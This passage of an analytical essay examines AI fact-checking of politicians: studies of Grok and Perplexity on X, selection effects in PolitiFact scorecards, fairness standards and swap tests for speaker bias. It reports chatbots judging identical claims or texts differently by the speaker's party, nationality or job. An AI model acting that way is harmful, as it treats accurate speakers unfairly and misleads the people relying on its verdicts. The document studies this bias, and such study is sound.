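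Bias could also affect which statements fact-checkers choose in the first place, and comparing their verdicts on shared claims can't detect that.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study of AI fact-checking in everyday use. It covers 1,671,841 English-language requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren cite a slightly lower count for the same bots and months, and Indicator, a publication about online deception, gives almost 1.4 million, so the count probably changed between versions of the study. Fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

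The researchers had human fact-checkers' ratings for a sample of 100 posts. Grok's verdicts agreed with these ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, close to the rate for a pair of Allen's freelancers.

If two fact-checkers agree on 64 posts out of 100, a bot can match both of them on those 64 but only one of them on each of the other 36, so its average agreement with them cannot exceed 82%. The bots' 54.5% should therefore be judged against 82% rather than 100%. They still did worse than a human fact-checker would have done, by a margin that was statistically significant but not enormous.

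Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through xAI's interface for software developers agreed with the fact-checkers more than the bot on X did. Their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The bot's lower figure may therefore reflect how xAI had set it up for X more than the underlying model's abilities. xAI also changed Grok's instructions during those months, so the bot's figure may combine several different systems.

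Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Republicans and Democrats who asked about the same post would therefore often have received different answers.

Both bots were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate when it came from a Republican-leaning account. Renault and colleagues note that earlier research found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people. The posts from Republican accounts may have been less accurate, or the bots may have learned a slant from their training text, which includes the work of fact-checkers. The posts also weren't a random sample, because users of both parties asked more often about posts by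 Republicans. Separating these explanations would require testing the bots on identical posts with only the author's party changed.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) had less favourable results, reporting in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* that AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

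Mantzarlis, who tracks the posts that users ask Grok about most, advises against trusting it on a single fast-moving story or on images from a conflict. But he thinks it may be right more often than wrong over a large number of posts. A rating of a person's truthfulness would depend on that overall accuracy.

### Tests of newer models

The bots in that study date from 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since, so some older results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models, most of them from late 2024 or early 2025, to predict PolitiFact's rating of more than 6,000 claims on the six-step scale. They scored the models using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A model scores higher when it finds more of the claims in each category and wrongly puts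 fewer others there, and all six categories count equally. Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online.

PolitiFact's rating scale explains some of this failure. In an earlier test that DeVerna and colleagues cite, the much older GPT-3 correctly classified nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims as true or false. On the full scale, it correctly labelled 10% of the claims rated True and 47% of those rated Mostly True. A Washington Post fact-checker would probably also have trouble guessing which statements PolitiFact had rated Half True.

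The best score rose to 0.90 when the researchers gave the models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to recognise the right article and copy its conclusion. The score is therefore little evidence of whether a model could check a new claim. It suggests that even those models could reliably report existing fact-checks when given them, which a system that describes a politician's record needs to do constantly.

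Two tests from the last days of August 2026 reached rather different conclusions about newer chatbots. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. Two days later, Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots had mostly debunked false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots did better than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

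In the second test, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. State propaganda attracts a lot of reporting, which may have made it easier to recognise than the claims Full Fact chose.

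Both tests used only false claims, as did the health study by Ghafoor and colleagues, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have done very well on all three. A system that rates people must also recognise true statements, because wrongly rejecting them would hurt accurate speakers most, and none of the three studies could measure that error.

Full Fact has also begun a broader benchmark, in which its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some questions were simple, and others covered contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots presented outdated figures as current or applied rules from one part of the United Kingdom to all of it, and in a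 handful of cases their answers changed from day to day. Outdated figures would be a particular problem for rating politicians, because a chatbot using an old statistic could mark a senator's correct use of the new one as false.

No published test appears to compare models released in late 2026 with fact-checkers' ratings of politicians' statements. Such a test would need several fact-checkers for each statement, or it would only measure how well a model imitates one organisation. Even if a model agreed with the fact-checkers as often as they agreed with one another, the test couldn't show whether it was as accurate as they are or more accurate, because some of its disagreements might be their mistakes. A better test would use statements that were disputed when fact-checkers rated them but were later settled by evidence such as a released document or a court record. Researchers could withhold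 that evidence from the model and see whether its verdicts or the fact-checkers' were correct more often.

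## Whether checked statements can be added up into a score for a person

A scorecard made from a fact-checker's verdicts could give a false picture of a person even if every verdict were correct, because it covers only the statements that somebody chose to check. This distortion, called the *selection effect*, arises when the checked statements are not a random sample of everything the person said.

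### How PolitiFact chooses what to check

PolitiFact's reporters search speeches, press releases and interviews for statements they can verify. They ask whether a statement is significant, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. Under PolitiFact's current methodology, they also ask whether it seems misleading or sounds wrong. That question steers them towards false statements, which is appropriate because few readers want a newsroom to confirm obvious facts.

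PolitiFact also considers who is speaking when it chooses statements to check. Hine (2025), in *How about a little less Trump?*, explained that it tries to check all sides "without keeping count", but gives more attention to the party in power and to people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, likewise said that if one person or party makes a series of inaccurate statements, PolitiFact checks more of what they say. Its chief correspondent told the journalism organisation iMEdD that it had checked Donald Trump about 1,300 times by May 2026.

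FactCheck.org skews the sample even further. According to Markowitz and colleagues, it typically stops work on a claim that appears to be true, so its readers rarely hear about accurate claims.

These rules are sensible for a news organisation, but they don't provide a way to estimate how often someone says false things. PolitiFact's Angie Holan acknowledged this in a December 2015 New York Times article, quoted in Bet On It's *All Politicians Lie*, writing that its ratings are "not intended to be statistically representative". The headline still said that some politicians lie more than others, and a chart showed the share of each politician's PolitiFact ratings that were False or Pants on Fire. The conservative columnist Timothy Carney called this "selection bias through the roof".

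Politicians have misused the tallies too, as PolitiFact's editor complained in June 2012 in *No, that's not what the Truth-O-Meter said* (Adair, 2012). A Democratic leader in New Jersey had claimed that PolitiFact listed Scott Walker of Wisconsin as the governor who told the most lies and put her own governor, Chris Christie, in the top five. PolitiFact rated her claim False because it kept no such list and had no complete accounting of governors. Michele Bachmann, while running for president, had boasted that PolitiFact rated everything she said in an earlier debate True. PolitiFact had rated one of her debate statements Pants on Fire, and it gave the boast the same rating.

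PolitiFact had partly encouraged people to read its tallies as scores. In a 2009 interview quoted by Smart Politics (2011), a University of Minnesota blog, Adair compared them to the statistics on the back of a baseball card and called them a sort of "batting average". But a batting average includes every official at-bat, while PolitiFact's tallies include only the statements its journalists found interesting enough to check.

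### Two equally truthful politicians

A short formula shows how large the selection effect can be. Let f be the true share of a politician's statements that are false. Let s_F be the chance that a fact-checker picks a given false statement, and s_T the chance that the fact-checker picks a given true one. If every verdict is correct, then on average:

share false on the scorecard = f·s_F / (f·s_F + (1 − f)·s_T)

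A person's score is the number of false statements on their scorecard divided by the total number of statements on it. Suppose two politicians, Adler and Boone, each make 1,000 statements, 10% of them false. Adler's false statements are outrageous and attract reporters, while Boone's are dull, and some of Boone's true statements are surprising enough to be worth checking.

| | Adler | Boone |
|---|---|---|
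| False statements made | 100 | 100 |
| True statements made | 900 | 900 |
| False statements checked | 20 (s_F = 0.20) | 10 (s_F = 0.10) |
| True statements checked | 18 (s_T = 0.02) | 27 (s_T = 0.03) |
| Share false on the scorecard | 53% | 27% |

Adler looks about twice as untruthful as Boone, and both look far less truthful than they are, even though no fact-checker made a mistake or favoured a party.

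Chance is a second problem. Even if Adler's 38 checks had been drawn at random from a very large record, the usual 95% margin of error on 53% would be about 16 percentage points either way. With 380 checks chosen the way the 38 actually were, the margin would shrink to about 5 points, but the score would still be 53%, so readers would have more confidence in a number that is just as wrong.

In the formula, s_F and s_T affect the share only through their ratio, s_F/s_T, which is 10 for Adler and about 3.3 for Boone. If PolitiFact doubled its chance of checking each of Adler's statements, true or false, the share would stay at 53%. So checking the party in power more often doesn't in itself worsen that party's percentages, though it does raise the raw count of falsehoods. The percentages change when the extra attention goes mainly to statements that sound wrong.

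Anyone who knew the ratio of fact-checkers' chance of picking a politician's false statements to their chance of picking true ones could use a scorecard to estimate how much of what the politician says is false. Fact-checkers found 14 of Senator Harrow's 40 checked statements false. If they were equally likely to pick her true and false statements, about 35% of everything she says is false. If their ratio for her is the same as for Boone, the figure is 14%, and if it is the same as for Adler, 5%. Nobody knows the ratio for any real politician, because nobody has counted the statements that fact-checkers passed over.

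### Why Republicans score worse than Democrats

Republicans have done worse than Democrats in most published counts of PolitiFact's ratings. For Smart Politics, the political scientist Eric Ostermeier reviewed more than 500 ratings from January 2010 to January 2011. PolitiFact had checked about as many statements by current and former Republican officeholders (191) as by Democratic ones (179). It rated 39% of the Republican statements and 12% of the Democratic ones False or Pants on Fire. The figures rise to 53% and 25% if they include the next rating up, then called Barely True and now Mostly False.

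The gap between the parties has since widened. The conservative media watchdog NewsBusters counted ratings of officials from January to October 2025 and found that 110 of 130 Republican statements were rated Mostly False or worse, compared with 13 of 45 Democratic ones (NewsBusters' *PARTISAN TILT* (2025)).

Such small numbers vary a lot. *Zero Lies!* (Graham, 2026) reported that PolitiFact had rated no Democrat Mostly False or worse in the first quarter of 2026. *PolitiFact TILTS Dramatically Against Trump and Republicans In Its 'Fact Checking'* (Graham, 2026) put the count for the year at 14 of 37, or 38%, by the end of August. Democrats probably did not become that much less truthful in five months.

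Ostermeier suspected a selection effect. He found it odd that PolitiFact had highlighted untrue statements from the party out of power, since Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress for nearly all of the period he studied. He also cited Adair's explanation that PolitiFact's staff check a claim if they think an official or talk show host is wrong. In MinnPost's *Politifact responds to U researcher's anti-GOP bias claim* (2011), Adair replied that PolitiFact is a news organization and chooses which facts to check accordingly, and that liberals had been accusing it of bias that same week. His reply fairly describes how journalists work, but it doesn't rule out a selection effect.

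In Ostermeier's count, PolitiFact rated 50% of statements by conservative commentators and advocacy groups Barely True or worse, compared with 41% for liberal ones. This gap was much smaller than the one among officeholders. Neither staff dislike of conservatives nor lower truthfulness among conservatives alone explains this difference well, because either should have produced a similar gap in both groups. But this part of the count covered only 80-odd statements.

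The Federalist's *How PolitiFact Slants Its Truth Ratings Against Republicans* complained that Trump's scorecard recorded six falsehoods for a single claim, that he had opposed the Iraq War, because PolitiFact had checked it six times. Mitt Romney got five false ratings for saying that Barack Obama had apologised for America abroad. PolitiFact had also checked Marco Rubio 87 times before he announced his run for president, more than it had checked Hillary Clinton during her whole 2008 campaign.

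Under the formula, if the two parties' officials had been equally truthful in 2010, the ratio of s_F to s_T would need to be about 3.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats to produce Ostermeier's figures. That is possible, since Adler's ratio is three times Boone's. For the 2025 figures, it would need to be about 13 times as high, or about nine times without Trump's 54 checks. It is hard to believe that selection alone, without slanted verdicts, produced a gap that large.

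Katie Sanders, PolitiFact's editor-in-chief, told PBS that the site checks both sides but sees "a serious volume difference". Testing whether the difference is real requires evidence that doesn't depend on PolitiFact's choices.

The selection effect is much smaller when fact-checkers check a whole speech instead of picking out individual statements. In 2024 the New York Times looked for every falsehood and exaggeration in one stump speech by Trump and one by Kamala Harris, and found 64 in his and six in hers, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. But the counts don't show how many statements each speech contained, and a comparison of two candidates is weak evidence about their parties.

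Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied what 9,000 politically active Twitter users shared during the 2020 election. Conservative users shared more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the sites. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, this means social media companies could suspend more conservatives even if their policies were unbiased. Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), in *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, found a similar difference among politicians, with Republicans linking more often to untrustworthy sites. Both studies rated whole news sites, though, and an unreliable site can publish an accurate article.

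*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) comes closer to judging statements. It uses data from Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections to posts and other users vote on them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, so one party's supporters can't easily get a note published on their own. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts in the period studied, and only 13 met this standard.

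The researchers examined 218,382 English-language notes on X from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans had written 60% of the posts that drew a proposed note and 70% of those whose note passed, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. The gap widened after the cross-party vote, which should have narrowed it if partisan Democrats had been flagging Republicans unfairly. A larger number of Republicans on X doesn't explain the gap either, because Democrats wrote more of the posts in a separate sample.

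Community Notes also has a selection effect, because volunteers decide which posts deserve a note and may skip dull falsehoods as readily as PolitiFact does. The researchers also inferred each user's party, mostly from the accounts the user followed. Two simpler methods reduced the ratio to 1.7 and 2.1. Still, X's volunteers and PolitiFact's editors both find more falsehoods among Republicans, though they choose and judge statements in quite different ways.

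The difference between the parties is probably partly real, at least in American politics over the past decade, and PolitiFact's percentages are probably a poor guide to its size. Lucas Graves, who studied fact-checkers at work, reached a similar view in the Columbia Journalism Review in 2013. He thought that because fact-checkers are drawn to outlandish claims, their ratings are fairly good for identifying flagrant disregard of the facts but bad for measuring honesty in general. His example was Bachmann, whose first 13 statements checked by PolitiFact were all rated False or Pants on Fire. A record like hers is unusual even after allowing for any plausible selection effect. But most politicians are far less extreme, and a difference between party averages is very little help in judging any one of them.

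### Falsity scores for public figures

Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, used PolitiFact's ratings to give a "falsity score" to 816 public figures and organisations that PolitiFact had checked at least three times. A True counts as 1, Mostly True as 0.8, and so on in equal steps down to 0 for Pants on Fire. The score is 1 minus the average rating, so 0 is the best score and 1 the worst.

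Someone with the minimum of three ratings, say Half True, False and Pants on Fire, gets a falsity score of 0.73. If PolitiFact had skipped the Pants on Fire statement and checked a true one instead, the score would be 0.40. A single editorial decision can therefore change a person's score by a third of the scale.

Mosleh and Rand used the scores for a different purpose, which such noise affects less. For each of about 5,000 Twitter users, they averaged the scores of the rated accounts that the user followed. Users who followed accounts with worse scores also tended to share news from worse sites. The averages explained 53% of the variation in site quality when professional fact-checkers judged the sites, and 29% when a politically balanced crowd did. So the scores contain information about the people rated, or about their audiences. Averaging over many accounts cancels out much of the luck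 in each score, but it would not remove a slant that runs through all of PolitiFact's choices. Mosleh and Rand say that liberal bias at PolitiFact could explain part of the partisan difference they found.

They also posted all the scores online, where anyone can look up a name and treat the score as a judgment of that person.

RJI's *True or false*, published by a journalism institute in Missouri in 2017, ranked named people. It averaged PolitiFact's ratings for everyone with at least four, counting True as 1, False as 0 and Pants on Fire as −0.10. Mitch Daniels, the former governor of Indiana, scored −0.03 on four checks, which works out to three Falses and one Pants on Fire. That put him below chain emails, which scored 0.03 on 178 checks. Four statements that PolitiFact picked because they sounded doubtful can't support such a conclusion about anyone.

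### If an AI system checked everything

An AI system could check every statement in a speech archive, or a random sample of them, as Forethought proposes. True and false statements would then have the same chance of selection, so s_F and s_T would cancel and the formula would return f. For a politician who is wrong 10% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 statements would estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points, provided the verdicts were right. This would be a large improvement on any existing scorecard, but it depends on the sampling. PolitiFact already has an internal AI system for rating claims, but faster ratings would not remove the selection bias if editors still choose which claims to rate.

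The system would have to record accurate statements as carefully as false ones. The Washington Post's long list of Trump's false or misleading claims can't show what share of his statements were false, because it leaves out the true ones.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as one statement. Suppose a governor says, "We cut taxes, hired 2,000 teachers and balanced the budget," and the budget isn't balanced. An AI system that splits the sentence into three claims finds one false out of three. Adair's 2013 principles give a compound statement a single rating for its overall accuracy, which might be Half True or worse. A speaker's score could change when the developer updates the software that splits sentences, even if the speaker's statements stay the same.

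Repetition makes a bigger difference. If a candidate makes 100 different claims, ten of them false, and says one of the false ones 50 times, counting each claim once gives 10% false, which better describes how many things the candidate got wrong. Counting every repetition gives 40%, which better describes what audiences heard. The Federalist's complaint about Trump and the Iraq War amounts to an argument for counting each claim once, and it has some force when the fact-checker decides how many repetitions to count. A system that checked everything would at least count repetitions the same way for everyone.

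Checking every statement would also fill the record with trivia. A senator who gets the date of a county fair wrong and one who invents a massacre would each count as having made one false statement. PolitiFact's preference for significant claims is a crude way to avoid this, since it leaves out the county fair. Random sampling removes that judgement about significance along with the bias. The developer would have to restore it by weighting statements for severity, and critics could dispute those weights much as they now dispute PolitiFact's choices.

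Vague statements can distort a score because they usually drop out of the calculation. A politician who makes 200 checkable claims, 20 of them false, is wrong 10% of the time. If advisers turn 15 of the false claims into slogans that nobody can check, the rate falls to under 3%, although voters are no better informed. A single score would reward this tactic. Reporting how many statements were too vague to check would expose it.

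Even a perfect count of clear, separate claims can rank two people the wrong way round if they talk about different things. Senators Oakes and Finch each make 1,000 statements:

| | Oakes | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 120 of 800 false (15%) | 40 of 200 false (20%) |
| Everything else | 4 of 200 false (2%) | 32 of 800 false (4%) |
| All statements | 124 of 1,000 false (12.4%) | 72 of 1,000 false (7.2%) |

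Oakes is more accurate than Finch both on the budget and on everything else, yet has the worse total, because Oakes talks mostly about the budget, where mistakes are easy. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It could also affect comparisons between parties, because the partisan gap in Community Notes varied by subject. Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts about health but 64% of those about the economy.

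Giving the two subjects equal weight would put Oakes at 8.5% and Finch at 12%, which restores the right order here. But the developer again chooses the weights, and when one senator is better on the budget and the other on health, that choice alone can determine who ranks first.

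## Testing whether an AI system treats speakers and political sides alike

Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 statements from each of two senators, and marks 200 of the Republican's and 100 of the Democrat's as false. Republicans will probably call the system biased. Whether they are right depends on what it means to treat two people alike.

One standard is equal results, under which an unbiased system would find about as many falsehoods in one party as in the other. Another is equal procedure, under which the same evidence leads to the same verdict no matter who is speaking. Equal results are easy to measure, and a developer who achieved them would probably hear fewer complaints. But if all the verdicts above are correct, the only way to bring both senators to 15% is to mark 50 of the Republican's false statements as true and 50 of the Democrat's true ones as false. Since the party gap in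 American fact-checks is probably partly real, a developer who insisted on equal results would build errors like these into the system. A party whose politicians became less accurate would also still be rated no worse than the other.

A milder version of equal results asks only that the system make mistakes about both parties equally often. This sounds hard to object to, but it can conflict with another reasonable demand, that a rating mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose the system gives each statement a probability of being true, and treats anything it rates at 40% as doubtful:

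| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Statements rated 90% likely to be true | 800 | 500 |
| How many of those are true | 720 | 450 |
| Statements rated 40% likely to be true | 200 | 500 |
| How many of those are true | 80 | 200 |
| True statements treated as doubtful | 80 of 800 (10%) | 200 of 650 (31%) |

The system is *calibrated* for both parties, meaning that 90% of the statements it rates at 90% are true, and 40% of those it rates at 40%. But a true statement from Party B is three times as likely to be treated as doubtful as one from Party A. When the parties' records differ, a calibrated but imperfect system generally can't avoid unequal error rates. Better evidence about each statement reduces the problem, because fewer true statements are rated at 40%. Calibration still seems a better aim than equal error rates, since readers can then take a rating at face value for either party.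 A developer should publish the error rates as well, because accurate politicians in Party B have a real grievance.

### Changing only the name

A *swap test* changes only the name, party or other attribute in a prompt and compares the answers. If the verdict on a statement changes when only the person credited with it changes, the test has found a *speaker effect*. OpenAI describes a swap test in its example of Mike and Maria, who submit the same proof and should get the same grade. Forethought also proposes swap tests, which it calls "flip tests".

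The method works well when the attribute has no bearing on whether the claim is true. It is harder to apply to real politicians, partly because changing the name can change what a sentence means. "I have never voted for a tax increase" may be true of one senator and false of another. A real politician's record is also evidence about whether a claim is true. Ann, the economist who was right 95% of the time, had about a 97% chance of being right about a new claim with weak evidence in its favor, while Ben had a 75% chance. A system that gave those two probabilities would show a speaker effect of 22 percentage points without any prejudice.

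The example of Ann and Ben also suggests how to tell the two apart. The gap between them almost disappeared when strong official figures supported the claim. If official figures settle a question and swapping one senator's name for another's still moves the answer by ten points, the senators' records can't justify the difference.

A swap test makes even less sense for a rating of the whole person. Two real senators have different records, so their ratings should differ. Requiring the same score for both would again mean requiring equal results. Most experiments avoid this problem by using speakers with no history, such as "a person from France" or an invented social media account.

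Passing a swap test also doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across speakers. Suppose a system ignores names but wrongly rejects 2% of true claims about the economy and 10% of true claims about immigration. If 80% of a senator's true claims are about the economy and 20% are about immigration, the system will reject 3.6% of them. For a senator with the opposite mix, it will reject 8.4%. If one party talks about immigration more than the other does, the system will tend to reject a larger share of that party's true claims, and swapping names won't reveal the difference.

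### Crediting a text to someone from China

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four AI models each write 50 short opinion texts on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, health care and Taiwan's sovereignty. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model then rated how much it agreed with each of the 4,800 texts under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. In one condition, the prompt named no author. In the others, it attributed the text to a person with no nationality given, a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed AI model, or one of the four models by name.

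When the prompt named no author, the models' average agreement with one another's texts was above 90%. Crediting the same texts to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. Averaged over all topics, the drop was modest, and largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 percentage points. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner and 14 for Grok 2, but by less than 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

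DeepSeek Reasoner gave 85% agreement to a text supporting Taiwan's independence when it was credited to "a person", and 0% when it was credited to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to follow the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 gave 95% to a text in favour of universal public health care from "a person" and 0% to the same text from "a person from the USA", because the text didn't match the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with texts credited to Chinese authors and slightly less with those credited to Americans.

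Germani and Spitale conclude that the models assumed people agree with their governments and judged the texts from that assumed viewpoint. This seems right, and it suggests that the result came more from judging whether a Chinese person would say this than from hostility to Chinese people. A dissident could still lose credibility, as could a Republican who criticises a tax cut or a Democrat who criticises a teachers' union, although a statement against one's own side is often more believable than usual.

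The study is a limited guide to fact-checking because all four models are now old and the texts were opinions, which cannot be rated correctly or incorrectly. To test whether the speaker affects judgements of truth, researchers need claims whose accuracy is already known.

### A line cook and an accountant

AlDahoul and Zaki did this with claims that PolitiFact had rated, keeping those at either end of the scale and leaving out any in the first person. They put each claim into a post from an invented account with a short biography. Four versions of an account might post the same sentence and differ only in whether the owner was a line cook, a warehouse lead, an accountant or a vice president at a logistics company. They tested whether a model would call the claim false more often when the poster had a lower-status job.

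AlDahoul and Zaki first looked at where such a bias might come from by comparing models before and after post-training, using 1,792 claims. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and preferred answers. It increased doubt of lower-status posters in the two models trained with Tülu-3, an openly published recipe, but not in those trained by Meta, Alibaba or Mistral. A Google model failed one of their checks, so its result doesn't count.

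Meta's own Llama assistant and the larger Tülu-3 model start from the same base model, but only the Tülu-3 model became more doubtful of line cooks. The difference therefore came from the training each received after that.

The effect was tiny, changing the probability that the model gave to "false" by less than one percentage point. In OLMo-2, the model studied most closely, only about 2% of pairs got different verdicts because of the poster's job. Before post-training, those differing verdicts favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 points, and afterwards they were about evenly balanced. An auditor who looked only at verdicts would therefore conclude that post-training had made this model fairer, while one who looked at the underlying probabilities would conclude that it had replaced slight leniency with slight suspicion.

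The researchers looked inside OLMo-2 and found that it registered the poster's job about equally well before and after training. Training on example chats changed whether a low-status job pushed the answer towards "true" or "false". The cause within those chats is still unknown. A search of 866,138 training conversations turned up no obvious group that paired low-status jobs with doubtful replies, so a developer probably couldn't have predicted the bias by reading the data.

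On 10 October 2026 they gave 800 of the claims to seven commercial models: three versions of Claude (Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5), three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and the older GPT-4o) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. None was more sceptical of posters with lower-status jobs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient towards them, by 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two other models showed hints of leniency, but these were not statistically significant after correcting for testing seven models. The claims were American and in English, so the results may not hold for others.

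In the same test, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a worse problem. When no account was shown, they called 68% to 70% of the true claims false. Treating speakers equally is worth little if a model rejects most of what they all say. The test was harsh because the models had to answer with their reasoning off or set low, but a product that checked thousands of statements cheaply might well run them that way.

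### When the poster has been wrong before

One kind of information about the speaker did affect all seven models, which treated a new claim as more likely to be false when the account showed two earlier posts rated false. The increase ranged from 1.3 to 7.0 points for the six models that gave ratings from 0 to 100. The record affected the confidence of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash but rarely changed their one-word verdicts.

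A listener with little other evidence should generally be more doubtful of a speaker who has made false claims before. This becomes a problem when an AI system does the same and its verdicts feed into a score that affects later verdicts. Suppose two speakers are equally accurate, but one was unlucky early on and already has two false ratings. Each then makes 100 claims that are hard to check. If the system marks 30 false for the speaker with a clean record and 35 for the other, the second speaker's score falls further behind. That lower score then counts against the speaker's next 100 claims, so the system keeps penalizing the speaker for the same two mistakes.

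A developer can reduce this by hiding the speaker while the system checks each statement, and using the speaker's record only when a user asks about the person. A model can often still recognise a famous quotation, or guess the party from a phrase like "the radical left", but hiding the speaker should remove most of the feedback for ordinary statements.

### Party labels

In another part of the study, AlDahoul and Zaki used 552 claims on politically neutral subjects and labelled the accounts posting them "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican", or gave them no party label. Post-training made Meta's Llama and Tülu-3 more likely to call Republicans' posts false, relative to Democrats' posts. The shift was largest in Tülu-3, at roughly 2.5 percentage points for a claim the model rated equally likely to be true or false. In OLMo-2, the shift went the other way. Three of the model families also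 called Democrats' posts false less often than posts with no label.

The study rightly presents this as a secondary result. Using neutral claims helps separate the effect of a speaker's party from the effect of a claim's content, but politicians mostly argue about subjects that aren't neutral. The comparison with unlabelled accounts is also hard to interpret, because people who state their party in a biography may differ from people who don't. The figures describe only how training changed a few open models. AlDahoul and Zaki didn't vary party in their test of the seven commercial models, so their study doesn't show how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would react to an R or a D after a name.

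The models didn't all move in the same direction, so a slant against Republicans doesn't look like an unavoidable effect of turning a text predictor into an assistant. The way AI assistants are trained therefore isn't enough to explain Renault and colleagues' finding that bots on X rated posts by Republicans as less accurate.

### Star signs and other safeguards

Effects this small are easy to find by accident if a study tests only jobs. AlDahoul and Zaki also gave their invented posters a favourite colour, a star sign, a favourite season and a pet, none of which could affect whether a claim about slot machines is true. Training changed how much the models reacted to these details too, in one case by more than it changed their reaction to jobs. The researchers therefore counted a job effect only if it was larger than the changes for these irrelevant details.

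The researchers also used the poster with two false posts as a *positive control*, to check that the test could detect an effect if there was one. If a model's answers don't change even for a poster with a record of falsehoods, unchanged answers for a line cook are little evidence that the model treats speakers alike. Three of the seven commercial models failed this check on one-word verdicts, but all seven passed it on the main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Of the 11 combinations of model family and size that the researchers tried during the project, five failed this check or another basic one, such as telling true claims from false ones.

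Finally, the researchers wrote down the rules for what would count as an effect before collecting each set of data. An earlier stage of the project shows why this is useful. A 7-billion-parameter model seemed to have acquired a strong bias against lower-status posters, but the effect came from how the researchers had rescaled the numbers, and the raw change was close to zero. Fixing the rules in advance also makes it harder to report only the interesting comparisons. If seven unbiased models each have a 5% chance of showing a false effect, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will. The rules were dated and protected against later edits, but they were not publicly registered, which would have been better.

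### Scores for four presidencies

A test can show that an AI system's answers are stable without showing that they are fair. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score 40 actions by the last four US administrations from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. Three configurations were versions of Claude, and the others came from Google and Mistral. Each scored the same actions twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026.

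All five configurations ranked the administrations in the same order. The average score was +2.65 for Barack Obama, +2.04 for Joe Biden, −0.67 for Donald Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. When two configurations scored the same action on the same day, one rated it good and the other bad only about 4% of the time.

The experiment can't settle whether those averages show bias, as a Republican could argue, or a bad record, as a Democrat could. Vasilyev didn't test whether naming the administration changed the scores, and notes that models trained on similar text may share the same errors. Claude Opus 5 also helped choose the 40 actions, so the selection may have skewed the results. The scores don't measure any president's honesty, because the question was whether policies did good, which involves values as well as facts.

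Alongside real actions, the experiment included 15 hypothetical reforms that belonged to no president. Researchers could credit each reform to Obama, Trump or Biden in turn and see whether its score changed. This swap test would be less useful for real actions, because chatbots would reject a false attribution, such as Trump signing the Affordable Care Act.

The most useful result for anyone planning a test is that the chatbots changed without notice. Halfway through the month, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service, and the average confidence of the chatbot's judgements fell by about a point on a five-point scale. On five days in September, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. It gave a score of zero to 8% or 14% of actions, depending on the setting, compared with 2.5% or less at other times. The cause is unknown. A developer or critic who tested it only on one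 of those days would have found it more neutral than it usually was.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI test

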